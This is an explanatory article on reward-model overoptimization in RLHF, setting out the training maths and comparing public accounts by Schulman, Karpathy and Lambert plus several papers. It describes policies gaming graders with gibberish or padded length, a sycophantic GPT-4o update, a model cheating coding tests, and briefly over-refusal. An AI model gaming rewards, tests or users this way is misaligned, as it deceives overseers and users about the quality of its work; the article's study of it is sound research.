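# Practitioner accounts of learned reward models being gamed in short reinforcement learning runs

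## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The training raises a score given by a second neural network, the reward model, which has learned from human choices between answers. Several researchers who run such training have said publicly that the language model begins to exploit flaws in the reward model after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, so a team has to cut the run short. The best-known statement is the August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL* by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

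### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code and learns to predict the next one. The resulting model has learned a lot but converses badly. Nathan Lambert, who has built several open language models, gives an example in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF. Prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and when he held office.

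Supervised fine-tuning produces much of that change. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard for several years.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. This stage is appealing because judging is easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece for a model to copy. It also works. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion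 parameters and no such training.

### Fitting the reward model to human choices

A reward model starts as a language model. Engineers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. Labelers compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, but they do not assign rewards, so engineers also need a rule that connects rewards with these preferences.

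The usual rule is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the probability that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes the strength as *e* to the power *r*, which lets *r* take any value, and the rule becomes the logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

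If the reward model gives answer A 1.5 and answer B 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a labeler chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since the formula uses only the difference. Equal rewards give a prediction of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picks A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the two rewards move slightly apart. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and a stronger push brings them together. Over many labelers, the pushes cancel when the gap matches the odds of the human choices, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same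 prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues collected these comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Each labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. The trained network returns a number for any text, including text unlike anything the labelers read.

### The objective, and one step of training

The simplest instruction to the policy would be to make the average reward as high as possible. RLHF in its standard form adds a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

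maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. To estimate it, the training program computes the probability of each answer the policy has just generated under both models, then averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. The result is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

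Small changes in token probability add up over a long answer. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5 percent more probable under the policy than under the starting model, the whole answer is about 17,000 times as probable. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.8 (200 × 0.049). With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.49, which reduces a reward of 1.5 to 1.01.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those in the reward model's training data. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are less trustworthy on other answers. In their later paper, Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate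 overoptimization of the reward model.

One step of training, also called an update or iteration, goes like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts. InstructGPT's pool held about 31,000, with no human labels attached.
2. The policy writes an answer to each.
3. The reward model reads each prompt with its answer and returns one number for the whole answer. The program subtracts the KL penalty.
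4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights a little. Answers that did better than expected become more probable, and answers that did worse become less so. If the expected result for a prompt is 0.8, an answer that nets 1.01 gains probability and one that nets 0.3 loses it.

InstructGPT performed the last of these operations with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The next step starts from the updated policy.

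No human takes part in this loop, and the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models, with only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can stop, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model.

A lower β lets the policy earn more reward but also passes on more of the reward model's errors. Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the policy that would result if training reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The probability of each answer would equal its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores one of them a full point higher.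 With β at 1, the trained policy would give the overrated answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it would give the overrated answer about 22,000 times as often.

### Why the reward is a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that someone optimizes because the one they want is too hard or too expensive to measure. RLHF is meant to produce answers that serve the person who asked, but training has no direct measure of that, so it optimizes a prediction of what hired labelers would choose.

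Some information is lost at each step between what the customer wanted and the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the customer meant. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward models predicted labelers' choices with 72 percent accuracy for labelers whose data they had trained on and 70 percent for others. Lambert adds, in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, that preferences shift with framing and context, and that a reward model has to reduce several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, to one number.

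The reward model did well by those percentages, since it predicted a labeler's choices about as accurately as another labeler would. But the percentages cover only the kinds of answers that labelers had compared. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest, which can include other kinds of answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth, and trained policies against smaller reward models that had learned from it. Random noise in a smaller model's scores would be a mild problem. If a score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. The policy would gain only half as much quality as score, but quality would never fall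 as the score rose. In the experiment quality did fall, so noise of this kind does not explain the result.

Gao and colleagues expect the cause to be mainly answers outside the reward model's training data, where score and quality are less closely linked. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy that follows this rule will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping. They mention seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

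### The shape of a run

Early in a typical run, the learned reward and true quality rise together, because the policy is picking up habits that labelers liked for good reason. Then quality levels off while the reward keeps rising. Overoptimization is the stretch after that, when quality falls and the reward still rises. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparison data raised peak quality and reduced the later decline, so the timing of the peak depends on the reward model as well as on the length of the run.

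The curve is hard to see during training because the team can track the learned reward at every step but not true quality. Lambert's *Over Optimization* emphasizes that a run past its peak looks healthy on the reward chart. To detect the decline, the team has to pay people for new ratings or run separate evaluations, even when the learned reward shows no problem.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. An overfitted model becomes more accurate on those examples but less accurate on held-out examples of the same task, so testing it on held-out data exposes the problem. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy's reward rises on validation data too, because the policy has become better at producing what the reward model scores highly. The fault is in the reward model's scores, so a team has to judge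 the outputs another way to find it, rather than test the policy on new prompts.

Overfitting and reward gaming overlap. Gao and colleagues observe that overfitting can count as a special case of optimizing a proxy at the expense of the real goal, where the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on everything else. A reward model can also overfit, which makes it a worse proxy for training the policy. This happened to Ouyang and colleagues when they shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset. The pairs from a single ranking are so alike that one pass through the data was enough to overfit the reward model. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

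### Rewards that need no learned judge

For some tasks, a fixed check can replace the reward model while the rest of the training loop stays the same. The check might compare the model's result with a known answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a program it has written. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and some developers have therefore dropped the KL penalty, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero, in which the verifiable reward climbs over about a million sampled answers while the policy drifts from its starting point, and he calls this pattern healthy. But he also describes models in large training runs of this kind that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving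 the task.

A fixed check also requires someone to define what counts as correct in advance, which wasn't possible for most of what InstructGPT's users wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18 percent.

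## What practitioners have said in public

Most public accounts of policies gaming a learned grader come from three people. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, co-wrote the PPO paper and worked on RLHF there until 2024. Andrej Karpathy worked at OpenAI and Tesla and has since commented from outside the AI labs. Nathan Lambert led post-training (the stages after pretraining) at the Allen Institute for AI, according to Understanding AI's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*. All three describe gaming, but only Karpathy gives a number of steps, and his figures range from 10 to a few thousand.

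### Schulman, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Schulman discussed WebGPT, a model that searched the web and wrote answers with citations, with Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL. OpenAI trained WebGPT in the same three stages as InstructGPT, and Schulman said that a team can repeat the last two. He explained that after "a little RL", the policy has exploited some of the flaws or noise in the reward model, which may also be inaccurate on the answers the policy now writes. The team then collects fresh comparisons, refits the reward model and trains the policy again.

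He did not say how much "a little" is. He described short runs as routine but each new round of comparisons as expensive. Schulman said that a rater might spend half an hour comparing two WebGPT answers, and that training then used only one bit of information from the comparison.

He worried less about noise in the ratings than about biases that raters share. People often prefer longer answers, he said, so the policy becomes verbose unless raters are told to reward brevity. New comparisons alone would not fix this, since the same raters would choose the long answers again. New comparisons would help with a policy that repeats one word, because raters would reject that, as they would the nonsense in all of Karpathy's examples.

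Schulman (2023) returned to the subject in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited talk at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. He described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. Lambert, who attended the conference, wrote up the talk in his newsletter, Interconnects, under the title *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. By his account, Schulman described how true quality rises and then falls, named repetitive answers as one sign of overoptimization, and showed symptoms from ChatGPT. Raters would probably reject such answers in the next round of comparisons, so the next reward model could correct the fault.

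Lambert writes that OpenAI measured KL distance from the starting model, and he gives no step count. Schulman's intuition was that PPO uses this distance less efficiently than best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers from an unchanged policy. His intuition came from the simulated-judge experiments he had run with Gao and Hilton, so his talk is not independent support for their results. Lambert was frustrated that public work on overoptimization relied on simulated judges. He also questioned whether KL was a useful measure of how much a model had changed, and was surprised at how convinced Schulman was by the scaling laws.

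In his own lectures, Lambert later listed three sources of error drawn from the talk: the reward model cannot fit human preferences exactly, it overfits its training data, and the policy is trained too hard against it. Stopping early directly helps only with the third, because the reward model's errors are present before the policy's training begins.

In 2024 Schulman, then head of post-training at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe" because the model is only trying to write a message that pleases a human (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*). They were discussing whether a smarter model might turn against its developers, so he was not vouching for the quality of the answers. According to Buteau, in *Lessons from John Schulman*, he moved to Anthropic that August and was chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab by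 2026.

### Lambert's PPO runs, 2024

Lambert has also described his own team's attempt in 2024 to make PPO work as well as industry researchers claimed it did. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* gives the results for a Llama 2 policy with 13 billion parameters. With the same comparison data, PPO scored 1.2 points higher on the team's evaluations than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The team then tried a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which raised some benchmark scores but not others.

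The PPO models scored well on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, even after a correction for length. But Lambert called them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" and said they showed why nobody should trust AlpacaEval scores blindly.

In this account, a named practitioner describes the faults of an identified model that his own team trained, which is rare among the public accounts. The faults were mild. He reports no gibberish or sudden collapse, and he does not give a number of steps after which the team had to stop.

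### Karpathy's post and video, 2024 to 2025

Karpathy posted *RLHF is just barely RL* on X in August 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that a policy quickly learns to game the reward model and may begin to answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", which the reward model scores as excellent. A team can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy will find others next time, so the team stops after "a few hundred/thousand steps".

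He called the post a rant and wrote it in the second person, telling readers what they would see if they ran RLHF too long. He didn't identify any run of his own. "A few hundred/thousand" could also mean 300 steps or 3,000.

In his February 2025 video for a general audience, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy asked viewers to imagine training a model to write jokes about pelicans. If people judged every joke, 1,000 updates on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 jokes each would take a billion judgments. To train a reward model, people might rank five jokes for each of 1,000 prompts, or 5,000 jokes in all.

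He said the jokes probably improve a little over the first few hundred updates. Then they "dramatically fall off the cliff", and after 1,000 updates the top joke might be the word "the" over and over, which the reward model scores as perfect. His advice was to train for perhaps a few hundred updates, "crop it" and ship the model.

He was more pessimistic about fixing reward models than he had been in the post. He said a team that keeps giving low scores to nonsense answers and retraining the reward model will "never win the game", because the supply of such answers is practically infinite. A team can improve the reward model, he said, but will eventually run into the same trouble.

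Lambert described similar failures in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, written when OpenAI released that reasoning model in April 2025. He wrote that overoptimization in RLHF had left models "repeating random tokens and gibberish". He attributed over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, to bad design instead. He gave no step count and named no run, but he trains such models, so his description lends some support to Karpathy's.

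### An LLM judge, October 2025

Karpathy's lowest number is for a different grader, an LLM judge. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training against one may work for 10 or 20 steps but cannot go on for 100 or 1,000. Patel had asked why developers reward only a model's final result instead of its progress along the way. Karpathy answered that partial credit is hard to automate. He said many laboratories prompt an LLM to rate an unfinished solution, but any such judge has billions of parameters and the policy will find ways to cheat it.

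He then described a case in which his team was training a model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge asked whether each solution was good. Training went very well, and then the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the model had solved every problem. When the researchers read the solutions, they found that each began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge had given full marks.

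Patel suggested that this amounted to training the model to do prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text for another model to follow. Karpathy thought that description was too sophisticated, because the string contained no instructions and was just nonsense that the judge happened to score highly.

In this case, unusually, the problem was visible in the reward chart. A team that watched only for sudden jumps would still miss the wordy answers Schulman described, because reward and length can rise together gradually.

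### Verifiable rewards and later statements, 2025 to 2026

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Willison (2025) quoted on 19 December, Karpathy called supervised fine-tuning and RLHF thin, short stages that use little computation, but he gave no new step count. He wrote that training on verifiable rewards can continue much longer because those rewards are objective and "non-gameable". He attributed most of that year's progress in capabilities to laboratories working through this new kind of training.

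"Non-gameable" is stronger than Andrej Karpathy's wording in February, when he said that a check against a known answer is very difficult to game. He has been much harsher about reward functions in reinforcement learning generally, calling them "super sus", or deeply suspect, in another post on X, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

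Lambert argues in *The art of the model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 readily cheated at coding because training on verifiable rewards had taught it to pass tests that did not cover the whole task. He thinks Anthropic did too much reinforcement learning on such imperfect data.

Lambert's 2026 lectures follow the chapters of his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One lecture slide lists the habits of overoptimized early chat models, including stock phrases, hedging and too many apologies. It also shows an answer that repeats "Javascript" many times. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main practical tool against these faults but gives no step count.

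The same lecture covers a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The updated model agreed with nearly anything a user said. One of its training rewards came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward outweighed the others. The model still did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it, though expert testers had said it felt off. The failure is closer to the shared bias that worried Schulman than to Karpathy's strings of nonsense, and more ratings from the same users would not have exposed it.

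Lambert also reports that some runs collapsed in his own team's work on TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that operate a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. Training became less stable when agents took more than 10 turns on a task, and the team saw no instability below five turns. Lambert attributes the instability to numerical problems, such as mismatches between the software that generates the agent's actions and the software that trains on them. A sudden collapse therefore does not by itself show that a policy has gamed its grader. Someone has to read the answers and compare them with the scores, as the researchers in Karpathy's story did.

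In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a passage attributed to Karpathy that divides tasks by how easily a program can check them. Unit tests either pass or fail, while writing is "much harder to explicitly judge". The passage explains why coding models had improved so quickly and does not mention gaming.

### The statements side by side

| Date | Speaker and position | Grader | What he reported | Steps given | Kind of statement |
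|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | Reward model | The policy exploits flaws or noise, so the team refits the reward model | "A little RL" | Rule of thumb from his team's practice |
| 2023 | Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | Reward model | True quality rises, then falls; answers become repetitive | None | Explanation, with symptoms from ChatGPT |
| 2024 | Lambert, trainer of open models | Reward model | Wordy, "a little unhinged" answers despite good scores | None | First-hand observation |
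| August 2024 | Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | Reward model | "The the the" in answer to many prompts | A few hundred or thousand | Rule of thumb and explanation |
| February 2025 | Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | Reward model | Jokes improve, then turn into nonsense | Gains for a few hundred, collapse by 1,000 | Rule of thumb with an invented example |
| April 2025 | Lambert, head of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI | Reward model | Random tokens and gibberish | None | General recollection |
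| October 2025 | Karpathy, at no AI laboratory | LLM judge | Perfect scores for solutions ending in "dhdhdhdh" | 10 or 20 may work, 100 will not; none for the episode | First-hand observation and a separate rule of thumb |
| December 2025 | Karpathy, independent | Reward model and verifiable rewards | RLHF is short; verifiable rewards permit much longer runs | None | Explanation |
| 2026 | Lambert, textbook author | Reward model | Evaluations peak and decline as reward climbs; "Javascript" repeated | None | Summary of his own and others' experience |
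| 2026 | Lambert, working on TMax | Training for terminal tasks | Collapses in long tasks, from numerical problems | None | First-hand observation |

### How Karpathy's numbers changed

Karpathy's limit on training steps fell from as many as a few thousand in August 2024 to fewer than 100 in October 2025. His 2024 post was about a reward model trained on human comparisons and used to score open-ended answers, while the 2025 interview was about a general LLM prompted to grade mathematics. LLM judges may be easier to game, but Karpathy never compares the two graders on the same task. He also doesn't give the batch size or learning rate, which affect how far one step moves the policy.

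He seems to have become more skeptical of LLM judges between the video and the interview. In the video he classed mathematics problems with known answers as verifiable, and said an LLM judge could compare a solution with the known answer fairly reliably. In the interview he said a policy can game an LLM "anytime" the LLM assigns the reward, and in one of his examples the prompt includes the correct answer. If the later warning is right, some of the training he had described as safe to run indefinitely has the same weakness as RLHF.

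In the video, Karpathy first used the figure of 1,000 updates in his calculation of a billion human judgments, and told viewers that these were "just cartoon numbers". A few minutes later he used 1,000 updates again as an example of a run that is too long. He didn't repeat the warning, but he didn't present the figure as a measurement either. The jokes were hypothetical, and he said only that they "probably" improve at first. The video therefore supports only a rough estimate that hundreds of updates are useful and thousands are too many. Even that conflicts with the post, which allowed for a few thousand.

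In the video, he says that a team never solves the problem by adding nonsense answers to the reward model's training data. In October he was less pessimistic, saying that after a few rounds of this such answers would "probably" become harder to find, though he was not sure because the judge might have a trillion parameters. This is closer to Schulman's account, in which a team routinely refits the reward model.

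These positions can be reconciled. A patched grader may always have another weak spot, as Karpathy says, but the length of a useful run depends on how long the policy takes to find it. If each repair doubled that time, a team could train usefully for many rounds against a grader that always had flaws. Neither Karpathy nor Schulman says how many extra steps a round of repair gives, so it is unclear how serious the limit is.

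### What the speakers saw and what they inferred

Karpathy placed himself among the people doing the training only in the "dhdhdhdh" story. His "we" could mean a small team or a whole company, and he did not name the laboratory or model or give a date. He said the case was "probably public" but did not say where.

He also didn't say at which step the reward jumped, so his story shows that a policy can find nonsense that an LLM judge scores highly, but not how soon. A listener could easily take the story as evidence for his rule of 10 or 20 steps, because he tells it right after stating the rule. But he says that training worked really well before the jump, and that stretch may have lasted more than 20 steps.

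In that case, the researchers observed that worthless solutions received a perfect reward. Karpathy thinks the judge gave the string an arbitrary score because no such string had appeared in its training. This is plausible and would also explain the repeated words in his other examples, but he describes no test of it. His claims that every patched judge has infinitely many further weak spots, and that a long enough run will always find one, go well beyond one case.

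Lambert's recollection of gibberish makes it more likely that this happens with reward models too. The wider agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw on one another. Lambert's lecture takes its account of quality rising and then falling from Schulman's talk and from Schulman's experiments with Gao and Hilton. Their agreement on that curve is therefore mostly one line of evidence, and it gives no rule about what happens within a few hundred steps.

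Other people who train models have mostly spoken anonymously. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that many companies at the 2023 conference told him they could not say publicly how much clever reward design was helping their products. In 2024 he was still relying on off-the-record conversations for the claim that PPO beats DPO by well over 5 percent. After Karpathy's interview with Patel, The Information reported that his comments had resonated with AI researchers, including some who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. They were responding to his general caution about the technology, and the report does not link their agreement to gaming. Karpathy told Patel that the laboratories were probably already training their judges against nonsense answers, but that they were too closed for him to know what they had achieved.

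## What counts as gaming a reward model

Practitioners who advise stopping early are guarding against three problems. The policy can collapse into nonsense that the grader scores highly, as in Karpathy's strings of "the". It can drift into a style that the grader scores too highly, such as long answers, flattery or stock phrases. Or the run can reach a plateau, where more steps bring no improvement. Early stopping works well against collapse but much less well against drift, which can begin in the first steps of a run. On a plateau, it saves only computing time.

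| | Learned reward | KL divergence | True quality | Reported onset | How a team notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Jumps, or climbs with a few extreme scores | Rises | Falls sharply | A few hundred steps or more, by practitioners' estimates | Reading answers; watching KL, length and perplexity |
| Drift | Rises smoothly | May rise, then fall back | Rises less than the reward, or falls | Within the first 200 steps | Testing for the particular habit |
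| Plateau | Flat | Flat or falling | Flat | 150 to 200 steps in one set of experiments | Comparing checkpoints |

Collapse and drift both count as gaming because the learned reward rises without a matching rise in quality. A plateau in quality counts only if the learned reward keeps rising.

### Collapse into nonsense

A reward model can score any text, but its training constrains those scores only for text like the answers that labelers compared. Labelers mostly compare fluent answers. If no labeler has to choose between a sensible paragraph and a page of "the" repeated, no training example pushes that page's score down. The score then depends on weights that training adjusted for other purposes.

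A reward model learns from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, so almost all possible answers are untested. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different answers of 20 tokens.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average, while random strings of tokens scored about −3.4. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring nonsense. Two versions of the search produced gibberish averaging 33.6 and 43.8, and at least 97 percent of it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

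Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't score highly just because it is unfamiliar. High scores on such text are rare errors that take optimization to find. Zhang and colleagues' search had no KL penalty and included text outside ordinary language from the start. A normal run starts with fluent prose and usually has a penalty for moving away from it, so the experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists, but not that a normal run would reach it within a few hundred steps.

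Reinforcement learning is good at finding such errors because it amplifies whatever scores well. As an invented example, suppose the policy produces an overrated fragment once in 10,000 answers, and each step uses 64 answers. The fragment then appears about once in 156 steps. When it does, its answer scores far above expectation, and the update makes the fragment more probable. Once it appears in one answer out of 64, it turns up about once per batch on average, and six more doublings put it in every answer. A run can therefore look healthy for a long time and then collapse in a few steps. The example also suggests that two runs with identical settings could collapse at quite different times.

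### A recorded collapse at 7 billion parameters

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance documented a collapse while training a policy with 7 billion parameters, using a standard version of PPO and a reward model of the same size. Open models were much smaller then, and teams outside the large laboratories had little experience with PPO.

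The usual charts looked fine, with the reward rising and the training loss settling, but the policy won fewer and fewer comparisons against the supervised model it started from. Both human judges and GPT-4 found that higher rewards did not mean better answers.

As preference fell, KL divergence from the starting model rose, answers grew longer, and perplexity dropped. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about its own next token. If it gives each token it writes a probability of 50 percent, its perplexity is 2; at 90 percent, it is about 1.1. Falling perplexity means the policy is settling into text it finds very predictable, such as a fixed formula. Zheng and colleagues recommended tracking these three quantities in place of reward and loss, since they need no human ratings.

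The distribution of rewards also changed. It kept the same shape while the run was stable, but after the collapse it grew a long tail, with some answers scoring far above the rest. This tail can be missed for a while if only the average is tracked. Zheng and colleagues thought that different prompts have different maximum rewards, so the best policy should come before the collapse.

They called the failure "pattern collapse" and described it as a policy trapped in fixed patterns. Long, formulaic answers are less extreme than Karpathy's example of "the" repeated endlessly, so this case falls somewhere between collapse and drift. They don't say at which step it happened, so their account can't confirm his figure of a few hundred steps.

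The length of a safe run depends on the setup. Zheng and colleagues tried many changes to PPO and found that limiting how far the policy could move mattered most. Clipping the rewards to a narrow range helped temporarily, but KL divergence and response length still rose slowly, suggesting a later collapse. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer. They combined it with reward clipping and several other changes in a recipe called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

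On prompts about harmful requests, human judges preferred the resulting English model 62 percent of the time and the supervised model 5 percent of the time. On ordinary requests, they preferred the English model 44 percent of the time and the supervised model 30 percent. But the researchers say they aimed for stability more than final performance, and a run can stay stable for 10,000 steps without improving throughout.

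### Drift toward an overrated style

Drift can happen on ordinary, fluent answers when the reward model gives too much weight to a feature that happened to accompany good answers in its training data. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test comparisons where their reward models disagreed most with people. The Chinese model had favored answers that were notably longer but often contained invented facts. The English model gave lower scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. When a prompt requested a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the model preferred a confident but wrong description to an answer that asked for more details.

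The most detailed early study of drift is about length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with users' upvotes as a proxy for preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote a better and a worse reply, as instructed.

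To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared rewards within each group before and after PPO. If the trained policy's answers score no higher than the starting model's in any group, the overall gain in reward must come from writing longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
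| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in learned reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of that gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the reward measured only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15 percent, so length still explained most of it. That share may be high for Stack partly because the starting model's answers were already near the length limit.

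The last row of the table comes from an experiment with no reward model. The reward depended only on the answer's length and fell as the length moved away from a target. Policies trained this way beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a reward model. With 500 test prompts, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the two sets of results are practically identical.

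The policies may still have learned more than to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. The length-trained policy did do worse on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty.

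The judges in these comparisons were language models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favor longer answers, and some of the extra length may have been useful. But neither possibility easily explains one result on WebGPT. When they rescaled the rewards during training, average length fell from 230 tokens to 128 and the learned reward fell too, yet the judges rated the shorter answers as highly as the long ones, so about 100 tokens per answer had raised the reward without making the answers better.

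#### Where the bias comes from

In the WebGPT training data, the longer answer was preferred in only 56 percent of comparisons, yet the correlation between length and reward across a model's answers to the same prompt was 0.72. A reward model that can learn little else from its data relies on the easiest clue, which here was length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had little confidence about most training examples, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length.

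Balancing the preference data for length sometimes worked. When the Stack comparisons were balanced so that neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage, PPO produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favored longer answers after the same balancing. On WebGPT, training against the balanced reward model did not raise the reward.

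The KL penalty does little to prevent drift toward longer answers because extra length adds little to the KL divergence. Suppose the starting model would end its answer at a certain point with 90 percent probability, but the policy always adds another sentence. This adds ln(10), or 2.3, to the KL divergence. At the coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.09, which is small compared with their reward gain of 0.82. A nonsense token that the starting model would write once in a million times incurs a penalty of 0.55, and two of them outweigh the whole gain. A penalty of this size therefore prevents most kinds of gibberish, unless the gibberish scores as highly as the strings Zhang and colleagues found.

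Comparing two reward models can also miss drift. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. A growing gap between their scores reveals errors that only one of them has. If longer answers win throughout the data, both reward models will learn to favor them, and the gap will stay small.

Drift also starts early. In Singhal and colleagues' runs of 150 to 200 steps, answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length. Zheng and colleagues saw the same early changes in length and perplexity with every version of PPO they used, including the stable ones, and took this as a sign of bias in the reward model.

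Singhal and colleagues also saw longer answers on all three datasets with direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Both methods learn from the same preferences, so a shorter reinforcement learning run would not remove the cause of the added length.

### A plateau

Singhal and colleagues chose their run lengths based on how quickly training converged. They also tried runs of up to 400 steps, which generally improved neither the learned reward nor the judges' preferences. KL divergence usually fell in the second half of a run, as the penalty pulled the policy back toward the starting model after the policy had gained most of the available reward.

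This is the opposite of Zheng and colleagues' collapse, where KL divergence climbed as preference fell. A team could reasonably stop either run at a few hundred steps, to avoid damage in the collapsing run and only to save time in the other. A 200-step run took Singhal and colleagues about 16 hours on two graphics processors.

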